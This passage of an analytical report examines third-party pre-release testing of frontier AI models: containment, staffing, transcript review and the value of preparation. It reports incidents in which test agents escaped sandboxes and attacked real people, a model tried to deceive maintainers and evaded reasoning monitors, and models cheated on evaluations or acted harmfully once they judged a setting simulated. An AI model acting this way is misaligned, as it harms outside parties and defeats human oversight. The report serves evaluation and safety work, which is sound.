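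OpenAI announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how it identifies high-risk evaluations, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. These are nearly all the subjects that rules of engagement have to settle, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how it would settle them.

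OpenAI has gone further in monitoring its own systems. In September, a model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a replay of a known incident is an easy test, but both times are much shorter than the three days that passed in the British case.

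Monitoring a cyber test is difficult because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular notes that existing tools also flag most of the legitimate activity, so reviewers have to search for one unauthorised attack among thousands of authorised ones. A monitor needs a precise scope to tell them apart. It should watch what the agent does on the network as well as what the agent writes. Anthropic tried new monitors that reviewed models' reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

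Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. In its August statement, it already advises evaluators to recheck fictional names before each run, because people register new domains all the time, and to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. Irregular usually turns an evaluation around in 48 to 72 hours, so both steps would have to be routine to fit within that time.

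Under the American practices, operators should also confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart the agents, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The practices also recommend canaries, in this case decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. UK AISI set out its own view of the most urgent practices on 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), but does not seek to make them mandatory.

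Independent reviews of the incidents are at different stages. METR has investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and is now examining Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's agreement gives METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to staff and to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents. The agreement does not cover the incident at UK AISI, which said in August that it intended to work with METR on a separate review. The two were still discussing the scope of that review. For now, UK AISI's own account of what went wrong there is the fullest available.

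### Realism against containment

UK AISI and Irregular both wanted internet access in cyber tests because an agent without it may seem less dangerous than it is. Real attackers look things up, download tools and adapt them. Irregular still holds that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

The evaluator could start every test in a sealed environment and consider opening the network only for tasks that the model fails, because a missing tool can explain a failure but not a success. This would reduce the number of risky runs, but the remaining ones would be on the hardest tasks, where agents seem most inclined to break the rules.

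Agents can get much of the benefit of internet access without an open connection. The evaluator can copy common tools and documentation into the sandbox beforehand, or allow downloads from a short list of addresses. It has to choose that list carefully, because a site that lets agents download software may also let them publish it. The UK AISI agents had internet access so they could fetch tools, which did not require the ability to message strangers.

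Containment can also make tests of behaviour less informative, because an agent that notices the restrictions may work out that it is being tested. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April, an agent in a sandbox on the institute's platform inferred that it was part of an evaluation, despite some countermeasures, and identified the institute by name. Explicit rules also limit what an evaluator can observe. If the prompt forbids internet access, the test no longer shows whether the model would have respected an unstated boundary.

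An evaluator can study that question in a simulation, where another model generates the responses to the agent's actions and no real person can be harmed. Anthropic and UK AISI have both used simulations to study unsanctioned attacks since the summer. But in Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about what this implies for the real internet, and a more convincing simulation would only partly settle that question.

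Zero Energy shows how much realism a simulated network can lose for technical reasons. UK AISI turned off one of Windows's main protections because it did not work well inside nested virtual machines. The network also had no human defenders, no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Each omission makes it harder to say what the models could do to a real company.

When containment and realism conflict, containment should usually take priority. A test that is too artificial gives a less certain result, but the evaluator can report that uncertainty and improve the test next time. A run that leaves its scope can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. An evaluator that wants to open the network should therefore have to show beforehand that it can detect and stop such a run. Anthropic now sets roughly this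 condition for tests of its unreleased models.

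## The people an evaluation needs

The last of the six preconditions is people. An evaluator can rent more computing power in an afternoon, but it needs its staff hired, their accounts working and their time set aside before the model arrives.

### Who has to be available

The evaluator's team has seven roles. If one is empty during a long project, the team can usually borrow someone, but in an evaluation that lasts only a few days, the gap affects the findings.

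| Evaluator's role | What the person does | What goes wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Judges whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory or on a real network | The team has a score but can't tell how dangerous the answers are |
| Engineer | Keeps the harness, tools and scoring running | One broken connection stops every run for a day |
| Elicitation specialist | Finds the prompts, tools and budget that bring out the model's best performance | The team mistakes a weak set-up for a weak model |
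| Statistician | Works out how many runs each claim needs | The team learns after the window closes that it made too few |
| Transcript reviewer | Reads what the model actually did | Cheating counts as success, and broken tasks count as failure |
| Security specialist | Watches the agents and can stop a run | An agent attacks real systems for days before anyone notices |
| Lead | Settles disagreements and signs off the findings | The report is still a draft when the developer decides on the release |

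The developer needs at least three people.

| Developer's role | What the person does | What goes wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison | Takes the evaluator's questions to whoever can answer them | A simple question about the checkpoint takes two days |
| Access engineer | Fixes accounts, rate limits and missing reasoning traces | The evaluator waits, or drops the tests that the fault affects |
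| Decision-maker | Can order a repair, restrict the launch or delay it | The finding arrives in time and changes nothing |

One person can fill several roles, and in a small nonprofit someone usually has to. An engineer can often double as the elicitation specialist. Having the person who wrote a task review its transcripts alone is riskier, because they will tend to see the behaviour they designed the task to provoke. The statistician can do most of the work before the window opens, and the domain expert is busiest near the end, when there are answers to judge.

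Larger teams also employ someone to coordinate the work. In August 2026, UK AISI advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who would decide the order of the work, spot technical blockers early and know whom to call about them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that costed CAISI's work in 2026, assumes one member of support staff for every six to ten technical staff and reports similar ratios at UK AISI and METR.

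### Staff and money at the two institutes

UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By spring 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times CAISI's.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
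| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million, going by comparisons with CAISI | $10–15 million |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 | $143,913 or $169,279 for 31 of the 34 posts it wants to add |
| Who can join | People who pass security vetting, normally after five years' residence in the UK | US citizens, working in person |
| Hiring | Advertising in August 2026 | No team hiring at the end of September 2026 |

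The American budget figures differ because people count different things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. IFP and Transformer get $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI and 34 new posts. NIST expects the extra money to raise the number of evaluation reports CAISI publishes in 2027 from four to eight. Even if Congress agrees, the posts will take time to fill, so NIST budgets for the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff from them in the first year. The new posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, but nobody with the title of biologist or statistician. Some of the data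 scientists and physical scientists may do that work, and IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical and biological tests with other agencies that have the experts.

IFP thinks CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. If anything, that looks low, because IFP seems too optimistic about how long tests last. It assumes a test suite will last for many years before it needs a major update, so CAISI could hire engineers to build the tests and later move them to other work. UK AISI aims for its tests to last 12 to 24 months, and models have been outgrowing tests faster than that. If CAISI moved its engineers after they built the first tests, it would probably need them back within a year or two.

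Pay is an obstacle to hiring. IFP bases its costs on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says that senior researchers would need more than that to turn down industry jobs. The best-paid posts in NIST's request offer about $26,000 less than that salary. CAISI has advertised technical jobs under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". But a shortage of candidates can't be the only constraint, because on 30 September 2026 the careers page of CAISSI, as NIST now calls the centre, listed six teams, none of which was hiring. NIST, its parent agency, has lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop.

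Vetting slows recruitment further. UK AISI requires SC ("security check") clearance for appointment to its programme manager job. It sponsors recruits who don't have clearance yet, but someone it chooses in the week of a launch will not be cleared in time to help. CAISI's citizenship rule involves no waiting period, but it permanently excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to set because many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares. New technical staff at CAISI must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of joining and again every year. That is soon enough for an ordinary hire, but a temporary recruit could finish a one-week evaluation before the form was due. An evaluator that borrows people at short notice should therefore get the disclosure before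 giving them a login. A long ban on anyone who had recently worked for a developer would be safer still, but it could leave an institute without its best elicitation specialists.

### When the contacts change

CAISI had three heads in four months of 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Khanna (2026), a letter from Congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary, describes Burns as ousted four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still onboarding. Fall resigned in July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios. Arvind Raman has been acting head since then while also directing NIST, which has about 2,700 posts. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

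CAISI's other troubles began before the vacancy. The administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, while Fall was in charge. Technical teams can evidently keep testing through a change of director. Transformer's sources said that CAISI's staff were carrying on with their testing and research. UK AISI has changed directors as well. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* a few months after joining as director, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026.

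The clearer risk is to decisions that only a director can make, such as what the institute will say when a developer disputes a finding at the last minute or another part of government wants it changed. CAISI's staff may now be less sure who makes those decisions. The centre officially reports to the director of NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that this could mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

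Lower in an organisation, a change of contact can delay an evaluation by days, because each new contact has to learn what the last one promised and may not know that a promise exists. According to an informal account by someone who took part in METR's early work with Anthropic, both organisations kept changing their points of contact because their teams were growing so fast. Anthropic was also rebuilding the systems on which it ran its models, which made it hard to keep a model available to METR with the right access controls. Anthropic had said that the collaboration took significant scientific and engineering support on its side. The account is one person's deliberately simplified recollection, but it is plausible without assuming bad faith by either organisation.

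The easiest protection is a shared address at each organisation, read by at least two people, and a short written record of what they have agreed. CAISI has a Partnerships team that manages its agreements with developers, so this knowledge does not have to depend on the director.

### Two launches in one week

New models arrive at uneven intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI launched two models in the first three days of September 2026 and three more on the 22nd. An evaluator that tested all five would have had two very busy periods with a long gap between them.

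Reading transcripts is the clearest example of the problem, because it takes so much time. An evaluation of agents can produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A team with only 500 to read, at 30 minutes each, would need 250 hours, which is more than six people work in a 40-hour week. If the window is three working days, the team would need more than ten people.

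Now suppose that the team does 24 such evaluations a year, which takes 6,000 hours of reading. A reviewer who works 46 weeks a year has 1,840 hours, so four reviewers have more than enough hours for the year, but only 160 in any one week. In that week they could read 64% of the transcripts from one launch, or 32% if two launches fell in the same week.

Two launches would fall in the same week fairly often even if developers ignored each other. If 24 launches were spread randomly through the year, any given week would have about an 8% chance of two or more, which works out to roughly four such weeks a year. Competition probably makes this more frequent, since a company has reason to answer a rival's launch with its own.

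If an evaluator hires enough reviewers for its busiest week, most of them will have no transcripts to read in an ordinary week, although they could build and repair tests in that time. The evaluator could borrow people instead. IFP suggests temporary assignments to CAISI from outside the federal government and unpaid loans of staff from partner agencies, but regards both as piecemeal. CAISI has also invited experts to work with it as guest researchers. In a launch week, a reserve list of ten borrowed reviewers is more useful than a budget for ten new posts, but only if the evaluator has already vetted them, given them accounts and let them practise on an older model's transcripts.

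Institutes can also divide the work. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. Sharing the work helps less when both institutes are short of people in the same week, and a joint evaluation needs a shared scope and a coordinator. Borrowing reviewers also doesn't relieve the developer's own surge in work, since its access engineer is likely to be working on the launch.

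### How much of the reading AI can do

Evaluators already use AI for much of the first reading of transcripts. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI explains that it had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks to check every transcript by hand, so it built a system in which language models search the transcripts for cheating. Evaluators can hardly skip this search, given that UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

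A scanner is a program, usually built around a language model, that looks for a particular kind of behaviour in each transcript. Like any other test method, it needs preparation. NIST describes a joint paper by CAISI, UK AISI and other evaluators that sets out the steps: preparing the logs, designing the scanner, then repeatedly checking its results and revising it until it works well enough. Evaluators can do nearly all of this with transcripts from older models. UK AISI and Meridian Labs have built Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for this work.

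Transect, which UK AISI released in October 2026, is more of an aid to a human reader. It helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose which parts to investigate and check their interpretation against the original transcript. This check matters because a fluent summary of a 30-hour run is easy to believe, and the reader can't tell from the summary alone what it leaves out.

AI reviewers make mistakes. In a joint exercise by government institutes in July 2025, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time. UK AISI reports that in most languages the models were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Models have improved a lot since then, so those rates are probably out of date. Leniency is still a concern because it is harder to notice than excessive strictness, which creates visible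 extra work.

Suppose 20 of the 500 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner flags 50 transcripts, including 16 of those 20. Three people read each flagged transcript so they can agree on how to score it, and one person reads a random 50 of the 450 that the scanner passed. The work falls from 250 hours to 100, which four reviewers can manage in a week. Two launches in the same week would take 200 hours, 40 more than the reviewers have. The scanner missed four cases, and the random sample has about a 38% chance of including any of them. If those four were successes on the longest tasks, they could change the result.

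A second scanner might catch some of the four. It would preferably be built on a different developer's model, because two scanners that share a weakness will miss the same things.

Evaluators can also produce fewer transcripts. UK AISI's optstop tool ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where the uncertainty is high. This works much better for measuring a success rate than for finding rare sabotage, because an estimate of zero can look stable for hundreds of runs.

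People still have to interpret the flagged transcripts. METR had to choose how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and SecureBio had to judge how practical Sol's DNA-screening method was. Someone must also put their name to the conclusion and defend it to a developer that wants to launch within days. If two models launch in the same week, the same lead may have to do this for both.

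## Whether preparation changes what an evaluation finds

Vetting reserve reviewers, writing tests a year ahead and rehearsing on old models all take money that an evaluator could spend elsewhere, for instance on testing models that are already public. That money is well spent only if preparation changes what the evaluator finds and what the developer does about it. The argument that it does has four premises:

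1. Preparation frees time inside the evaluation window.
2. Evaluators spend that time on elicitation, repeated runs and transcript review.
3. This extra work changes their findings.
4. The better findings reach the people deciding on the release while they can still act on them.

The arithmetic of a five-day window supports the first premise, which fails only if the developer shortens the window in response to the preparation.

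Evaluators don't publish records of how they use their time, so there is less evidence about what they do with the time they save. A team could spend it on a more polished report or on another developer's model. But METR typically needs one to two weeks for its runs and reviews even with a finished test suite, so it is unlikely to run out of useful work in a short evaluation window.

The best-supported premise is that extra work by evaluators changes what they find about the same model. UK AISI saw models complete a 32-step attack only when given larger token budgets, and transcript review cut METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon by more than half.

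The weakest premise is that better findings arrive in time to matter. A developer can respond to a finding by fixing something, which may take a day, or by delaying the launch, which is far more expensive. Public examples of fixes are easy to find, but clear examples of an outside finding delaying a frontier release are much rarer, and many of the most thorough outside reviews were published after the release.

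### METR and the o1 models in 2024

METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and twelve with the smaller o1-mini. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so METR's experience with running earlier models only partly applied.

METR was otherwise fairly well prepared. It had task suites for autonomy and for AI research, results from other models for comparison, and a procedure for interpreting failures, which it had published in March (METR, 2024). The procedure separates "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a limit on the model's ability, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. For example, an agent that works out the right answer but garbles the command for submitting it has failed spuriously. METR had already used these definitions to classify 152 failed runs by agents based on GPT-4o.

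A small amount of work on the harness made the o1 models perform substantially better than they had in METR's first set-up. Even then, METR found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated. But METR thought that about 70% of the failures it had observed were probably spurious, which made the comparison hard to interpret.

For example, suppose a new model solves 40 of 100 tasks and an older one solves 45. If 70% of the new model's 60 failures are spurious, fixing all 42 could raise its score to as much as 82. It would probably rise by less, because some of those runs would still fail for a real reason. The evaluator can say that the new model solves at least 40 tasks, but has no good grounds for saying that it is weaker than the old one.

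METR therefore declined to put a confident upper limit on what the o1 models could do. It cited the fixable failures, the models' strong reasoning and planning, and how much they had gained from only a few days of work on the harness. That gain suggests that further work might have improved their performance again.

This is good evidence that time spent on elicitation changes scores, and that six days was too short for a new kind of model. It is weaker evidence that preparation changes them, because METR could not finish adapting its harness to o1 until it had access to the model. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by lending METR an early reasoning checkpoint to practise on, or by sharing what its own staff had learned about running one. METR's preparation did leave most of the six days for work on the harness. A team that still had to write its tasks would have had only the first, lower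 scores, and might not have known they were misleading.

The extra work also did not change the main result, as the models still did not beat the best public one. It mainly changed how much METR was willing to conclude from that comparison. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, "we found no increase" is quite different advice from "we could not rule one out."

### The safeguard work of 2025

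METR had one short engagement to evaluate o1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer collaboration, which began with consultations and grew over about a year into a partnership in which the two institutes tested Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), on the same day in September. UK AISI did this work to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

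A continuing relationship between a developer and an institute should help most with testing safeguards. After developers repair a filter, they need somebody to attack the repaired version. An institute that had to negotiate access each time might never test that version. Its staff would also have to relearn how the filters fit together, which people who had attacked them a month earlier would already know.

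CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the institutes found a weakness in them, instead of patching only that weakness. NIST credits the evaluations with "concrete security improvements".

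A one-day repair is the best evidence that findings can reach a developer in time. To happen that fast, someone at the institute has to know whom to tell, the recipient has to trust the report, and an engineer has to be free to act. Two organisations that haven't worked together before could easily spend a day working out where to send the report securely.

But every account of this work comes from one of the organisations that took part, and each had reason to present the partnership as a success. Readers also can't learn from these accounts what the same experts would have found in a single week without the relationship. UK AISI needed only six hours of expert work to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards in 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether its staff were that fast because they had practised on OpenAI's systems for years or because the safeguards had a weakness that any skilled attacker would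 have found.

The repairs were also in the developers' interest. OpenAI would have wanted to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' computers, no matter who reported it. The 2025 work is therefore much better evidence that evaluators can help a willing company than that they can restrain one that resists.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The 2026 evidence is more about access to information than speed. Anthropic publishes periodic reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses whether misaligned models might cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

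Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, so their agreement could lapse as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if nothing else gets worse. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

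The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. They could therefore tell readers that the withheld examples had lowered their assessment of the monitoring, but not what the examples were.

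Two more of METR's reviews followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) examined the section on models automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It found the evidence inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. METR had much deeper access for the August report, with four of its researchers spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they had internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by 15 July. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

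In each of these cases, METR learned nonpublic information and changed its view, twice becoming less reassured. This is fairly strong evidence that access to information, one of the six preconditions, changes findings. It does not show that arranging access early makes a difference, because METR was not working against a launch date.

The dates also show that such findings can come late. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted version of Anthropic's first pilot report, written answers and staff interviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

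| What METR reviewed | Date of review | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | 12 weeks after the release of Opus 4.1 |
| Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | 5 weeks after its release |
| February 2026 report, automated research | 8 May 2026 | 13 weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | 20 October 2026 | About 3 months after the period assessed |
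| August 2026 report, automated research | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks after the date assessed |

These were reviews of a company's reasoning rather than pre-release tests, so METR did not miss a deadline. The reviews could still affect what Anthropic did next. For example, METR first reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and by 3 March Anthropic had sent METR a revised version. But the model had been public since 5 February. If only a review of this depth can reveal that monitoring is weaker than it looks, starting faster in a one-week window won't be enough to reveal it before release.

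### Why the evidence does not isolate preparation

METR reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-5 in August 2025 than about o1-preview eleven months earlier. It was better prepared by then, with a new method for measuring time horizons and a set of questions for OpenAI. But it also had weeks instead of days, saw some of the model's reasoning traces, and already knew how to run GPT-5 because the model resembled its predecessors. Any of these could explain the firmer conclusion.

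Comparing evaluators doesn't reveal much about the effect of preparation either. The best-prepared evaluators also tend to have the most money and the most experienced staff, and they get the deepest access because developers trust them. Even when several teams test the same model, they rarely test it in the same way. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly evaluated a version of o1, but they reported separate methods and results for their software and AI development tests. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released. If the three teams' results had disagreed, nobody could have said whether the cause was preparation, method or the version of the model.

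METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report come closer to a fair comparison. METR examined the report twice within a few weeks, once with light access and once with deep access, and wrote more about the public version's errors in the deeper review. But the two reviews covered different risks, and the deeper one took far more time and staff. A longer review of misalignment might have confirmed what Jurkovic and colleagues already thought.

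Unpublished evaluations distort the record further. Suppose ten prepared and ten unprepared teams each test a model with the same hidden flaw, and eight of the prepared teams and three of the unprepared teams find it. The true success rates are 80% and 30%. If the teams that found nothing never publish, readers see a 100% success rate in both groups, so preparation appears to make no difference. Some evaluators do report failure, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, but an evaluator whose access never worked has little to report and may need the developer's permission to publish it.

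The opposite bias is also possible, because developers are more likely to announce partnerships that went well, and both sides had probably prepared for those. Working out which bias is larger would require a list of all engagements, including abandoned ones.

Redactions can hide the evidence even when an evaluator does publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anyone studying how preparation affects findings would need this kind of detail, such as what METR believed in its first week and what changed its mind.

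No published study appears to have isolated the effect of preparation on evaluation results. The closest studies keep the model fixed and vary the token budget or the harness. They show how much the set-up affects results, but not whether teams that prepare end up with a better set-up.

A direct test would give teams of similar skill five days with the same older model, which organisers had altered to contain a known flaw. Half the teams would have a month to prepare. If the true detection rates were 80% with preparation and 50% without, the study would need about 39 teams in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. There are probably fewer than 78 qualified teams in the world. Hiding several flaws in the model would reduce the number of teams needed, but not in proportion to the number of flaws, because a good team is likely to find most of them and a weak team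 few.

Until somebody runs such a study, the case for preparation is that delays take up a large share of a short evaluation window, and that there is good evidence that elicitation and review change results. This is enough to justify easy steps like testing a login on an older model, but it is much less clear that it justifies keeping a large reserve staff.

### Objections to readiness as a goal

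Preparation, like a fixed scope, may help evaluators find known dangers but miss new ones. UK AISI had prepared to measure whether its agents could take over a simulated network, but in July 2026 the agents attacked real people. Familiar test formats also miss some dangers. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that tests with a single prompt can miss harm that emerges gradually over a conversation.

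But evaluators can also prepare for open-ended work. METR (2026) includes in its evidence eight open-ended challenge tasks, which range from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also charts incidents of misbehaviour by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Evaluators can use a scheme like this to classify an incident they had not designed a test for. Unprepared teams are hardly better at noticing surprises, because they spend the evaluation window repairing connections. The objection justifies reserving some time for exploration, but evaluators still need to arrive with tests prepared.

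The worry that readiness invites short windows is harder to answer. In the earlier example of a 20-day evaluation, preparation saved seven days. If the developer then cuts the window to 13 days, the evaluator has as much time for testing as it would have had without preparation, and the developer gets the whole benefit. If the developer cuts the window to five days, the evaluator is much worse off. Something like this may have happened to UK AISI, whose time with Anthropic's models had shrunk to three working days by Opus 4.6. There is no evidence that UK AISI's efficiency was the reason, but a developer that sees good work done in three days has little incentive to offer more time.

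Refusing to prepare would probably not bring the longer windows back. Launch schedules seem to matter more to developers than evaluators' convenience, and METR got only six days with o1-preview even though its methods were much less mature then. A prepared evaluator knows how long its full suite takes, so it can at least list exactly which tests it dropped because of a short window and which claims it can no longer support. An evaluator that squeezes everything in without comment loses that leverage in bargaining for more time.

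A more thorough approach is to schedule the deepest evaluations independently of launches. METR favours periodic assessments over assessments at each release, and it found that broad, deep access let it bound the risk without some of its earlier caveats. Periodic assessments suit risks that arise inside the company, because those risks don't begin at launch. They are less useful for checking a safeguard that the developer changes in the week before launch.

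Well-organised testing can also make a release look safer than the evidence warrants. Readers told that "external experts tested the model before launch" cannot tell whether the experts ruled out a danger or merely failed to find it. In the post that Ryan describes, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its example was a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in crisis, and running the test more efficiently would not make the score less misleading.

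Evaluators described as "independent" can also differ greatly in their access and freedom to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers don't need approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier. Few people who read that both organisations reviewed Anthropic's work will know about these differences, and the assurance such reviews provide has commercial value to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

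Still, a chaotic evaluation can lend false assurance just as easily, because the developer can announce that it took place. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the limits of their work. Jurkovic and colleagues put the limits of their scope and access at the top of their review, and in November METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Preparation helps a little, because an evaluator that has agreed its publication rights beforehand doesn't have to argue for such a table in launch week, but journalists and customers may still read no further than "low risk".

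The last objection is that a fully prepared evaluator may still have no power to delay a release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that access to companies like Anthropic depends on company policy. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Developers pledged in the accord to partner with external auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge and still release a model that its evaluators consider dangerous.

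This is largely right today, and better preparation will not change it, but the preparation is not necessarily wasted. CAISI had no power to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI still fixed the flaws that CAISI found. Evaluators can also publish their findings, and under its October 2026 terms with METR, Anthropic cannot veto those about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Publishing before launch could embarrass a company into waiting, while publishing 16 weeks later is more likely to influence how it handles the next model.

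The objection is strongest when the developer should delay the release but doesn't want to. In that case, the evaluator needs a law, a contract or a customer that will enforce its finding. The finding must also be ready by the deadline, because an official who can block a launch only until a set date gains little from a report that arrives later.
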